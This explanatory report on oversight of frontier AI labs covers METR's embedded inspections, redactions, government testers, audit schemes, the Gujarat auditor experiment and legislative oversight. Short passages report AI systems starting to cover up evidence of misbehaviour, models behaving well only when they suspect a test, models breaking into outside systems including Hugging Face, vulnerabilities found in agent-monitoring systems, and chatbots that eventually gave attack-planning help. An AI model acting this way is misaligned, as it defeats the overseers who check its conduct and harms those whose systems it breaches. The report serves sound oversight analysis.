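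Reviews of this kind require fairly few resources, and they make a lab set out its reasoning for others to challenge. However, the lab has already decided what the document covers. A good reviewer will notice a bad survey but may miss an incident that the lab never mentioned.

### What redaction removes

On the same day as that review, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, a question METR had set itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

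METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can see only part of the basis for its conclusions. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

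Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He conceded that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would have exposed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about.

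Labs have a respectable argument for keeping some evidence secret, though it is also very convenient for them. The stronger the evidence that a lab has found a dangerous way to accelerate its research, the stronger the case for hiding it. Competitors would benefit from instructions for reproducing the method, so there is no easy way to publish the evidence in full. A government inspector with security clearance could read it, which is one reason private inspection is not enough on its own.

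The redactions affected some of METR's findings more than others. METR published its calculations from benchmark scores, including how much the result changes with the method, so outsiders can dispute them. Its central estimate from those scores is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure is 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers, and other choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. But readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration, which rests on evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

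In the terms of the economic models, METR's conclusions about causes are a claim that readers can't check. They are still more credible than the same claim from Anthropic, because METR doesn't profit if the public thinks Anthropic is safe. That holds only while METR is independent, so doubts about an inspector's independence matter more when redaction is heavy.

McCandlish described the assessment as separate from the embedded programme. Its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information in METR's post, whereas the October arrangement allows only narrowly defined redactions. How narrow those are in practice will depend on whether METR can still publish evidence like this.

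### An inspection of several labs at once

METR used another procedure for the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Each also supplied private information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but had no right to approve it.

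Participating companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This removes the pressure to disclose that Grossman's and Milgrom's models describe, because a lab loses nothing by leaving an inspection that nobody knew about.

Suppose that labs' safety scores are spread evenly over the same 0-to-1 scale and that any lab scoring below 0.3 withdraws. The published scores would then average 0.65, although the true average is 0.5. A reader who didn't know that labs could withdraw would think the industry was safer than it is. Nobody outside can tell whether a fifth company took part in the pilot and left.

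METR openly acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it pushed back only on redactions it considered fairly important. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

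| Inspection | What the inspectors saw or will see | What the lab can hold back from publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | The unredacted report, internal critiques, answers to questions | In the November 2026 review, any non-public information |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, with details of their use and monitoring | Non-public facts about itself, or its entire participation |
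| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, with three exclusions | Narrowly defined categories |
| Apollo's team at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | Confidential information, and staff statements that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms |

### Who acts on the findings

When METR finds that an Anthropic report doesn't support its conclusion, Anthropic decides what to do. No regulator has to open a case, and the company doesn't have to withdraw a model. After the November assessment, McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own safety framework and new steps to strengthen its safety and security practices. This response is reasonable, but Anthropic's management chose it and will judge whether it is enough.

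Labs have their own reasons to act on some findings. In the spring of 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Any company would want to know about such vulnerabilities, since an intruder or a misbehaving agent could exploit them. A lab has less incentive to act on a finding that it should delay its next model, because a delay costs money and helps competitors.

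Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. A lab could address this by committing in advance to what it will do if an evaluator reports a certain result. Without that commitment, someone with legal authority has to read the reports.

### Government inspectors

Governments could give inspectors that authority, but most government inspectors don't have it either. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests frontier models by agreement with the companies and has no statutory power to demand access to them. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart, both of which had "safety" in their names until 2025, tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release with the companies' permission.

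The American centre has had more trouble. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. According to Investing News Network's *Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" Reshapes US AI Governance, Sparks Controversy*, its new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as an end to the use of national security as a pretext for regulation. The centre is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

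In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's connection to the White House had become closer. Officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Critics fear that someone there could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

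CAISSI could use more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. METR, a nonprofit, raised commitments worth seven times CAISSI's annual funding in half a year. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since then. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

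CAISI needs a lab's consent to test an unreleased model and, in practice, the administration's goodwill to do much with the results. A government scientist whose superiors don't want a report published has fewer options than a nonprofit, which can at least publish its disagreement with a lab.

The executive order of June 2026 kept federal review of new models voluntary, so government inspectors can't require a lab to show them a model. The government can still stop a model, however, as it did that same month when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two.

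CAISI is in an awkward position because it tests models for the Commerce Department, which also restricts them. The threat of another withdrawal gives labs a reason to cooperate with CAISI's testers, but also a reason to be careful about what they hand over, since a frank answer might help the testers' colleagues justify the next restriction. It would help if labs could see which results would lead to a withdrawal, but the White House has declined to publish its framework for vetting models.

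The European Union has gone further in law. Its AI Act lets the AI Office require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation and any other information the office needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If the documents are not enough, or the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The European Commission, which includes the office, can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

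The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules. On paper, its inspectors don't need a lab's invitation, because a lab that refuses them access risks a substantial fine, whereas one that refuses METR does not. The powers have limits, though. They cover models on the European market, so they are poorly suited to a model that a lab in California keeps for its own researchers. The Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry, so its inspectors aren't free of political pressure. And the office still has to know which documents to ask for, which is much easier for someone who works inside the lab.

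### The comparison with bank examiners

UA.News reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is apt as far as daily work goes, because both kinds of inspector can follow a decision as it develops and question the people making it.

Bank examiners have far more power than METR. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them, and their agency can order it to raise capital or stop a line of business. METR can only publish its findings. That is still one advantage over American bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential by law, so the public may hear nothing until a bank is in trouble.

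Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the analogy works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026). Big banks get teams of examiners who rotate and can draw on decades of experience. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic in the same article and hoped other labs would follow. They can both be right, since six people inside a lab are a great improvement on none even if they are too few to audit it.

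Bank supervision's poor record also suggests that legal powers and desks in the building won't be enough. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His confidential 2009 report, based on interviews with New York Fed staff, described supervisors who deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors and softened their findings until everyone could agree on them. One employee told Beim they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

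These examiners didn't depend on the banks for their salaries or their right to enter, but they did depend on them for information and cooperation, and they worked among bankers every day. METR's staff at Anthropic are in a more delicate position because they share an office with people who are often former colleagues or friends. Many of these people sincerely care about AI safety, and it is easy to be too generous to people who clearly mean well.

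Supervisors can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and has long limited how many years each can stay at one site, to try to keep them independent of the operator. For many years the limit was seven. New inspectors take time to learn where a plant's weak points are, and rotation does not guarantee vigilance. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission had resident inspectors at the plant, and it had agreed to let the operator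 postpone an inspection that would have revealed the damage sooner. Its inspector general found that concern about the cost to the operator had influenced that decision.

AI labs would find rotation harder to arrange. The commission can replace one trained inspector with another from its own staff, whereas few people outside the labs can do METR's work. Moving the same few evaluators between Anthropic and OpenAI would keep them from growing too close to either lab, but the labs fear it would spread their secrets. A lab could more easily rotate organisations, for example by having Apollo re-examine a conclusion METR had reached a year earlier. Apollo would have less reason than METR to defend that conclusion.

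### Small teams, cautious models and revocable access

Even a fearless inspector would have far too much to read. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, and Anthropic's employees and agents produce new evidence every day. Krell points out that inspectors with the same access as employees get the same volume of documents, and expects a team of six to spend most of its capacity keeping up.

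Inspectors can use AI to search the records, and most of METR's free model use at Anthropic was for data analysis. This seems unobjectionable for an inquiry into test scores, but it is more questionable when an inspector uses one of the lab's models to investigate whether those models are deceiving people.

Embedding evaluators helps with models that behave well only when they suspect a test. An evaluator can compare a model's test results with records of its ordinary work inside the company, where it had less reason to think anybody was checking. Apollo plans to use such records at OpenAI. But their quality depends on the systems that collect them, and METR found gaps in the monitoring at both companies. METR also warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as critical security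 systems.

Access is the part of the arrangement a lab can most easily withdraw. AP notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit what outside evaluators see and dispense with their evaluations altogether. A lab would get some bad publicity if it ejected METR. It would get less if it let an agreement expire, narrowed the next one or took a few weeks longer to answer each request.

The exception is a model whose weights anyone can download. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several assessments that METR made of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't stop an inspector from running the model, removing its safeguards and publishing the results. But the inspector still learns nothing about what happened inside the company, and the leading American labs don't publish the weights of their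 best models.

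## Audits and the question of who pays the auditor

An inspector looks for anything that seems dangerous, while an auditor checks a lab against a standard written in advance. The auditor follows a method that another auditor could repeat, and gives an opinion that people can rely on without seeing the evidence. For example, an insurer can't send a team into every lab to check how well it protects its model weights, but it can ask for a clean audit opinion.

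METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports without an agreed standard for how strong their arguments needed to be. METR could say that an argument was weak, but without that standard, a reader couldn't compare the verdict with one on Google or OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a lab's security, decision-making and internal use of models as well as the products it sells. They also want each audit opinion to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Otherwise a lab could keep displaying a certificate for a model it had since retrained.

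Auditors currently have few standards to audit against. The six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but CNA reports that their minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work a month before the labs set those standards.

### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor can ask whether a lab follows its own safety framework, or whether the framework is good enough. A lab can pass a compliance audit because its framework requires very little.

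Suppose one lab promises to have outside experts test every new model for help with biological weapons and to wait two weeks for their results, but releases a model after ten days. A second lab promises to "consider biological risks" before a release, and does so in a half-hour meeting. An honest auditor would report a breach at the first lab and full compliance at the second. If customers and regulators read only the auditors' opinions, labs will learn to promise less.

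Compliance audits are still worth having, because without them even a strict framework is only a set of unverified promises. An auditor who has to explain how it tested each promise will also find it awkward to write about one that is too vague to test.

Judging whether a framework is adequate means deciding how much risk is acceptable. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, attempts to define this. Under its definition, a lab has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model would bring benefits worth $5 billion and a disaster would cost $100 billion, the model passes if the chance of disaster is below 5 per cent. Two auditors could read the same evidence and reach opposite decisions, with one putting the chance at 1 per cent and approving the model, and the other putting it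 at 10 per cent and rejecting it.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be anything from a few weeks of tests to a permanent presence with access to everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

- AAL-1: the auditor spends a few weeks on a particular system, with limited private information. It relies heavily on what the lab tells it. This is the best of current practice.
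- AAL-2: the auditor spends months on the company as a whole, with internal documents and staff interviews. It takes less on trust, but still assumes that nobody is systematically deceiving it.
- AAL-3: the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and checks more of the lab's systems and procedures for itself.
- AAL-4: the auditor checks continuously, and has enough access to rule out any deception that would change its conclusions.

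The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. Nobody can yet audit at the two highest levels. One idea for making such audits possible is to have an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive for the auditor to read, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

If a law requires audits without specifying a level, labs may buy the cheapest kind. Checking whether a lab followed its release procedure requires an AAL-2 audit. An AAL-1 audit only reports how one of the lab's systems behaved, which is little evidence of whether staff followed the procedure. Even an AAL-2 audit is much better at catching a careless lab than a dishonest one.

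### Auditors on the lab's own staff

Internal auditors work for a company but report to its board, so they don't answer to the managers whose work they check. Listed companies and banks have had them for decades. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe how a lab might do the same. A chief audit executive would propose a list of things to examine, the board would approve it, and the audit team could hire outside specialists where it lacked the skills.

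One attraction of an internal audit team is that it could examine each release as it happened. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly external audit could be three releases behind by the time the next audit starts.

The team could examine the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls) or how the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues think audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger but also go out of date fastest, need the scarcest experts and are the most likely to delay a release. Audits of decision-making stay current longer and mostly need ordinary auditing skills. A lab could start on those almost at once, for instance by checking whether the person with authority to stop a release received the test results before the release went ahead.

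Internal auditors should have better access than any outsider, but the lab pays them and its board can replace them. In practice, a founder who controls the board may be able to replace them too. Internal auditors are still useful to a conscientious director. CNA reports that the companies in the White House accord will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January. Without its own auditors, such a committee would depend largely on what management chose to tell it.

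Outsiders don't automatically see any of this work. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to report assessments of their risk management to their board or an equivalent body. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to boards, and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

A lab could give an external auditor its internal team's working papers and a list of problems that management hasn't fixed. The auditor could then retest a sample, which would save a lot of time, but the auditor might miss the same problems the internal team missed.

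The list of internal audits would be useful to outsiders even if the findings stayed secret. If a lab announces each spring that its auditors will examine how it monitors its agents, overseers will know that a result exists and can ask for it.

### What the law requires so far

Illinois has gone further than any other American state. Its SB 315 requires third-party audits to verify that the largest AI companies comply with their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The audits will be annual and start in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill, which Transformer takes as a sign that they don't expect it to be onerous. Because the audits test labs against their own policies, they are easiest to pass for a lab with a weak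 policy.

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a California state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any lab to hire one. If somebody sues a lab over harm, an audit that meets a recognised standard counts as evidence but doesn't decide the case.

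An earlier version of the bill was stronger. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks on legal compliance. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments on 24 August that removed a proposed state commission and the plan for state safety standards. California will therefore vouch for auditors' competence without defining what makes a lab safe.

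The other law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register from January 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the law's independence rules. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or employment interest is likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier labs.

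| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Must a lab have an audit? | What the auditor judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Whether the lab follows its own safety policies |
| California SB 813 | Law | No | The risks of an AI system, if a developer hires an IVO |
| California AB 1405 | Law | No | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Yes, every year, with reports at least every six months on the largest labs | Compliance and, at the largest labs, adequacy |
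| Anthropic's proposal | Private draft | Yes, regularly | The developer and its models |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act deals separately with compliance and adequacy. A company counts as a large frontier developer if, over three years, it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to hire a third party every year to check whether it followed its own framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the lab could make it read the records on the premises and forbid it to take notes.

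A lab with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also need an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the lab's framework and practices were adequate, including for models that only its employees use. Its reports would go to the government and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't negotiate changes to a finished report before officials saw it. The public would get a redacted copy, but officials could read the full version and rule on whether the lab had removed too much.

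These are better terms for access and publication than most evaluators have negotiated. The rules on funding and appointment are weaker. An IVO would have to disclose its funding and show that it was independent of the AI industry, but each lab would still choose its IVO from the few that are licensed. The bill doesn't say who should pay. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act still relies on IVOs, as does Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

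Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. Under the bill, which Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including Illinois's audit requirement.

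OpenAI supports the audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A lab that already pays for careful testing may want its competitors to pay for it too, so OpenAI's support doesn't prove that the audits would be weak. But a lab has less to fear from an auditor it can choose.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors comes from factories in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

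The state of Gujarat required plants that might pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. Economists and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants in the industrial areas around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the others under the old one.

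The new system made several changes together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat fee, fixed in advance and high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff went back to some plants, without warning the auditors, and measured the same pollutants again. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

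Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old one, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

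Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported far more honestly when the pool paid them than when the plant did. So the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This should worry anyone who thinks AI auditing will be safe as long as the auditors have good character.

Because most of the changes took effect together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central pool, probably the easiest part, might get much less than the full benefit.

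### From 473 plants to about five labs

A central pool would be fairly simple to set up for AI. If five labs each paid $20 million a year, which they could easily afford, the pool would have $100 million a year, ten times the budget of the federal centre that tests frontier models.

Anthropic has said that evaluators' funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long run, according to CNBC (2026). For now it pays Accenture directly for Faculty's evaluators, citing the urgency of the work. The reason is fair, since no pool exists, but the arrangement leaves Faculty in much the same position as the auditors under Gujarat's old system.

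The pool would have to cover computing as well as salaries. METR took no payment for investigating how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, according to a news article on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

Random assignment would be harder because there are so few auditors. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reports, and Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, has about 30. Some auditors would be ineligible because they already work for the lab, and others would lack the right skills. If only three organisations could audit a lab's monitoring systems, the lab would have a one-in-three chance of drawing its favourite, though it still couldn't sack an auditor that displeased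 it.

This protection matters more because AI auditors have few potential clients. A pollution auditor who annoys one plant can find another, but an AI auditor who earns all its income equally from two labs would lose half of it if one left. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?" A pool that paid auditors regardless of their verdict would remove most of that worry, though an individual auditor might still hope for a job at the lab.

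A back-check requires something a second team can measure again. In Gujarat, the second team could return to the same chimney. An AI lab would have to keep the exact version of the model, with the same safeguards and test settings, so that the second team could rerun the tests. The team can't reproduce an interview with an engineer, but it could read the notes and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

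The number of checks matters too, so it would be better to recheck a few findings from every audit than to recheck one whole audit in five. If somebody rechecks a random fifth of all readings, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked. With only five labs, rechecking one whole audit in five would leave an 80 per cent chance that nobody looked at any given false report.

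Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit and an instrument that gave a number, so there was little doubt about whether a report was false. An AI auditor can be lenient without lying, by picking an easier test, accepting a thin explanation or deciding that a breach wasn't serious. The experiment therefore supports reform most strongly for audits of specific claims, such as whether a lab ran a required test and reported the score correctly. It is weaker evidence about how to get a fair judgement on whether a safety framework is adequate.

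The plants had another reason to clean up, because the regulator that received the reports could fine or close them. Honest audits of AI labs will have less effect if they go to an agency with little power to act on them.

### The case for competing verifiers

Many supporters of IVOs think that government is the wrong body to write detailed rules for AI. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published in AI Frontiers, summarises their case before criticising it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposes "regulatory markets", in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and each lab must buy oversight from one of these regulators. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a similar system, which he calls private governance, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into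 model legislation.

Officials understand frontier models less well than the labs do, and a detailed rule may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. Private verifiers could hire specialists quickly and update their tests whenever the models changed. Competition should reward verifiers that find cheaper or better ways to establish that a model is safe, while a state agency could keep using a poor testing method without losing business to a competitor.

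LawAI objects that the labs would typically select and pay the verifiers. A verifier can win a lab's business by being thorough or by being lenient, and a lab in a hurry may prefer leniency. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, partly agrees. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on labs for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom is funded by philanthropists and says it takes no donations from frontier labs or other corporations.

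Freedman answers that the government can take away a bad verifier's licence. This works well when bad results show up quickly. A government that licensed private car inspectors could compare the accident rates of the cars they passed, but catastrophes from AI should be too rare for that. Suppose a poor verifier leaves each lab with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, and a good one cuts this to 0.1 per cent. After ten years of overseeing five labs, the poor verifier would still have a 61 per cent chance of having had no catastrophes, compared with 95 per cent for the good one. Officials couldn't safely tell them apart by results, so they would have to examine the verifiers' methods, which requires much of the expertise the system was supposed to let them do without.

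The FRONTIER Act is meant to make the threat of losing a licence more serious. Under the text introduced in the US House of Representatives, the Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless the IVO showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the lab failed to make. This rewards IVOs for speaking up, but it may also encourage them to recommend every fix they can think of to protect their licences. A lab that receives 200 recommendations may then overlook the few that matter.

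The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. Without this protection, few small organisations would take the work, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes the financial penalty that might offset the temptation to please a client.

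LawAI would require labs to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that was lenient with a dangerous lab would have to pay for some of the damage, so it would have a reason to send in good auditors. Labs could still shop around, but an insurer that ignored dangers to win their business would be risking its own capital.

Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as agents that damage customers' systems, than to the catastrophes that IVOs are supposed to prevent. If a policy covers $2 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, the insurer bears only 2 per cent of the loss. It also has to price the policy without any history of similar disasters.

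The dispute becomes more serious when a certificate protects a lab in court, because the lab then has more to gain from finding a verifier that will grant one. LawAI notes that an earlier version of California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability if they met an accredited organisation's standards. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five independent verification organisations, whose approval would help a company in court without shielding it completely.

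American financial regulation offers a compromise. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress let listed companies go on paying their auditors but gave the job of hiring them to a committee of independent directors. It also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with standard contracts that make it harder for labs to shop for a friendly auditor.

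Credit rating agencies gave top marks to many of the mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 crisis. The companies selling those securities had chosen and paid the agencies. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to many such securities, but the final law told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it. A similar system for assigning auditors to AI labs would probably be easier to create now, before a large auditing industry has a stake in the existing arrangement.

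### The case for public auditors

A government can also do some of the auditing itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. They found that public bodies were more involved where the potential harm to third parties was large, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies help to design the checks, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise the auditors.

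Frontier AI looks more like aviation on all of these measures. It also has very few developers, which makes a public auditor easier to run and competition among private auditors harder to sustain. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could handle most audits of governance and security, where other industries have plenty of experience.

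The study shows what regulators do but doesn't measure whether their choices work. A formally public system can still leave most of the checking to the company. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

Public auditing would also need far more staff than the United States has provided. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees. If each cost $250,000 a year, the federal centre's $10 million budget would pay for 40, with nothing left for computing. Stein and colleagues suggest combining public money with industry fees, which could cover the shortfall without making any auditor depend on a particular lab.

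Funding would not protect public auditors from politicians. A private auditor with a legal duty to publish might have been harder to silence than the federal centre, which no longer publishes safety reports.

Stein and colleagues also suggest that a public body could appoint private firms from a pool according to their expertise. A fairly small change to the FRONTIER Act could allow this. At present the developer "shall retain" a licensed IVO. If the Commerce Department assigned the IVO and collected the fee, labs could no longer pick a lenient one. The department could still pick a lenient one itself, so the law would need to require it to assign IVOs at random or publish its reasons for each choice.

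## Legislatures: reporting duties, questions and subpoenas

A legislature can get information from AI labs by passing a law that requires every lab to report certain facts, or by investigating a particular matter, asking questions and compelling answers if necessary. A reporting law keeps working when control of the legislature changes hands, but it covers only what its drafters thought of. An investigation can take up new questions as evidence emerges, though it requires someone to suspect a problem and the people who run the committee to want to look into it.

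### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways Congress finds trouble in federal agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire-alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and complain about them, and it responds to their complaints.

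McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, where other people report violations, to patrols, where legislators inspect a sample of agencies' work themselves. They were replying to scholars who had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did so little patrolling. Patrols use up legislators' time on agencies that are mostly following the rules, and they still miss violations outside the sample. Alarms bring legislators the cases that somebody cares about, and other people do much of the work of finding them.

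Random inspections of records would work badly at AI labs, because serious incidents are rare. Anthropic had to search 141,006 evaluation runs to find its models' three break-ins, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. If each break-in occurred in a single run, an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of them.

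Congress does a little proactive oversight. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, its investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that all four at first applied their safety restrictions but later produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. The GAO didn't need the labs' permission because it tested publicly available products, but this also meant it learned nothing about unreleased models. OpenAI objected that the tests were months old and used an older version of ChatGPT.

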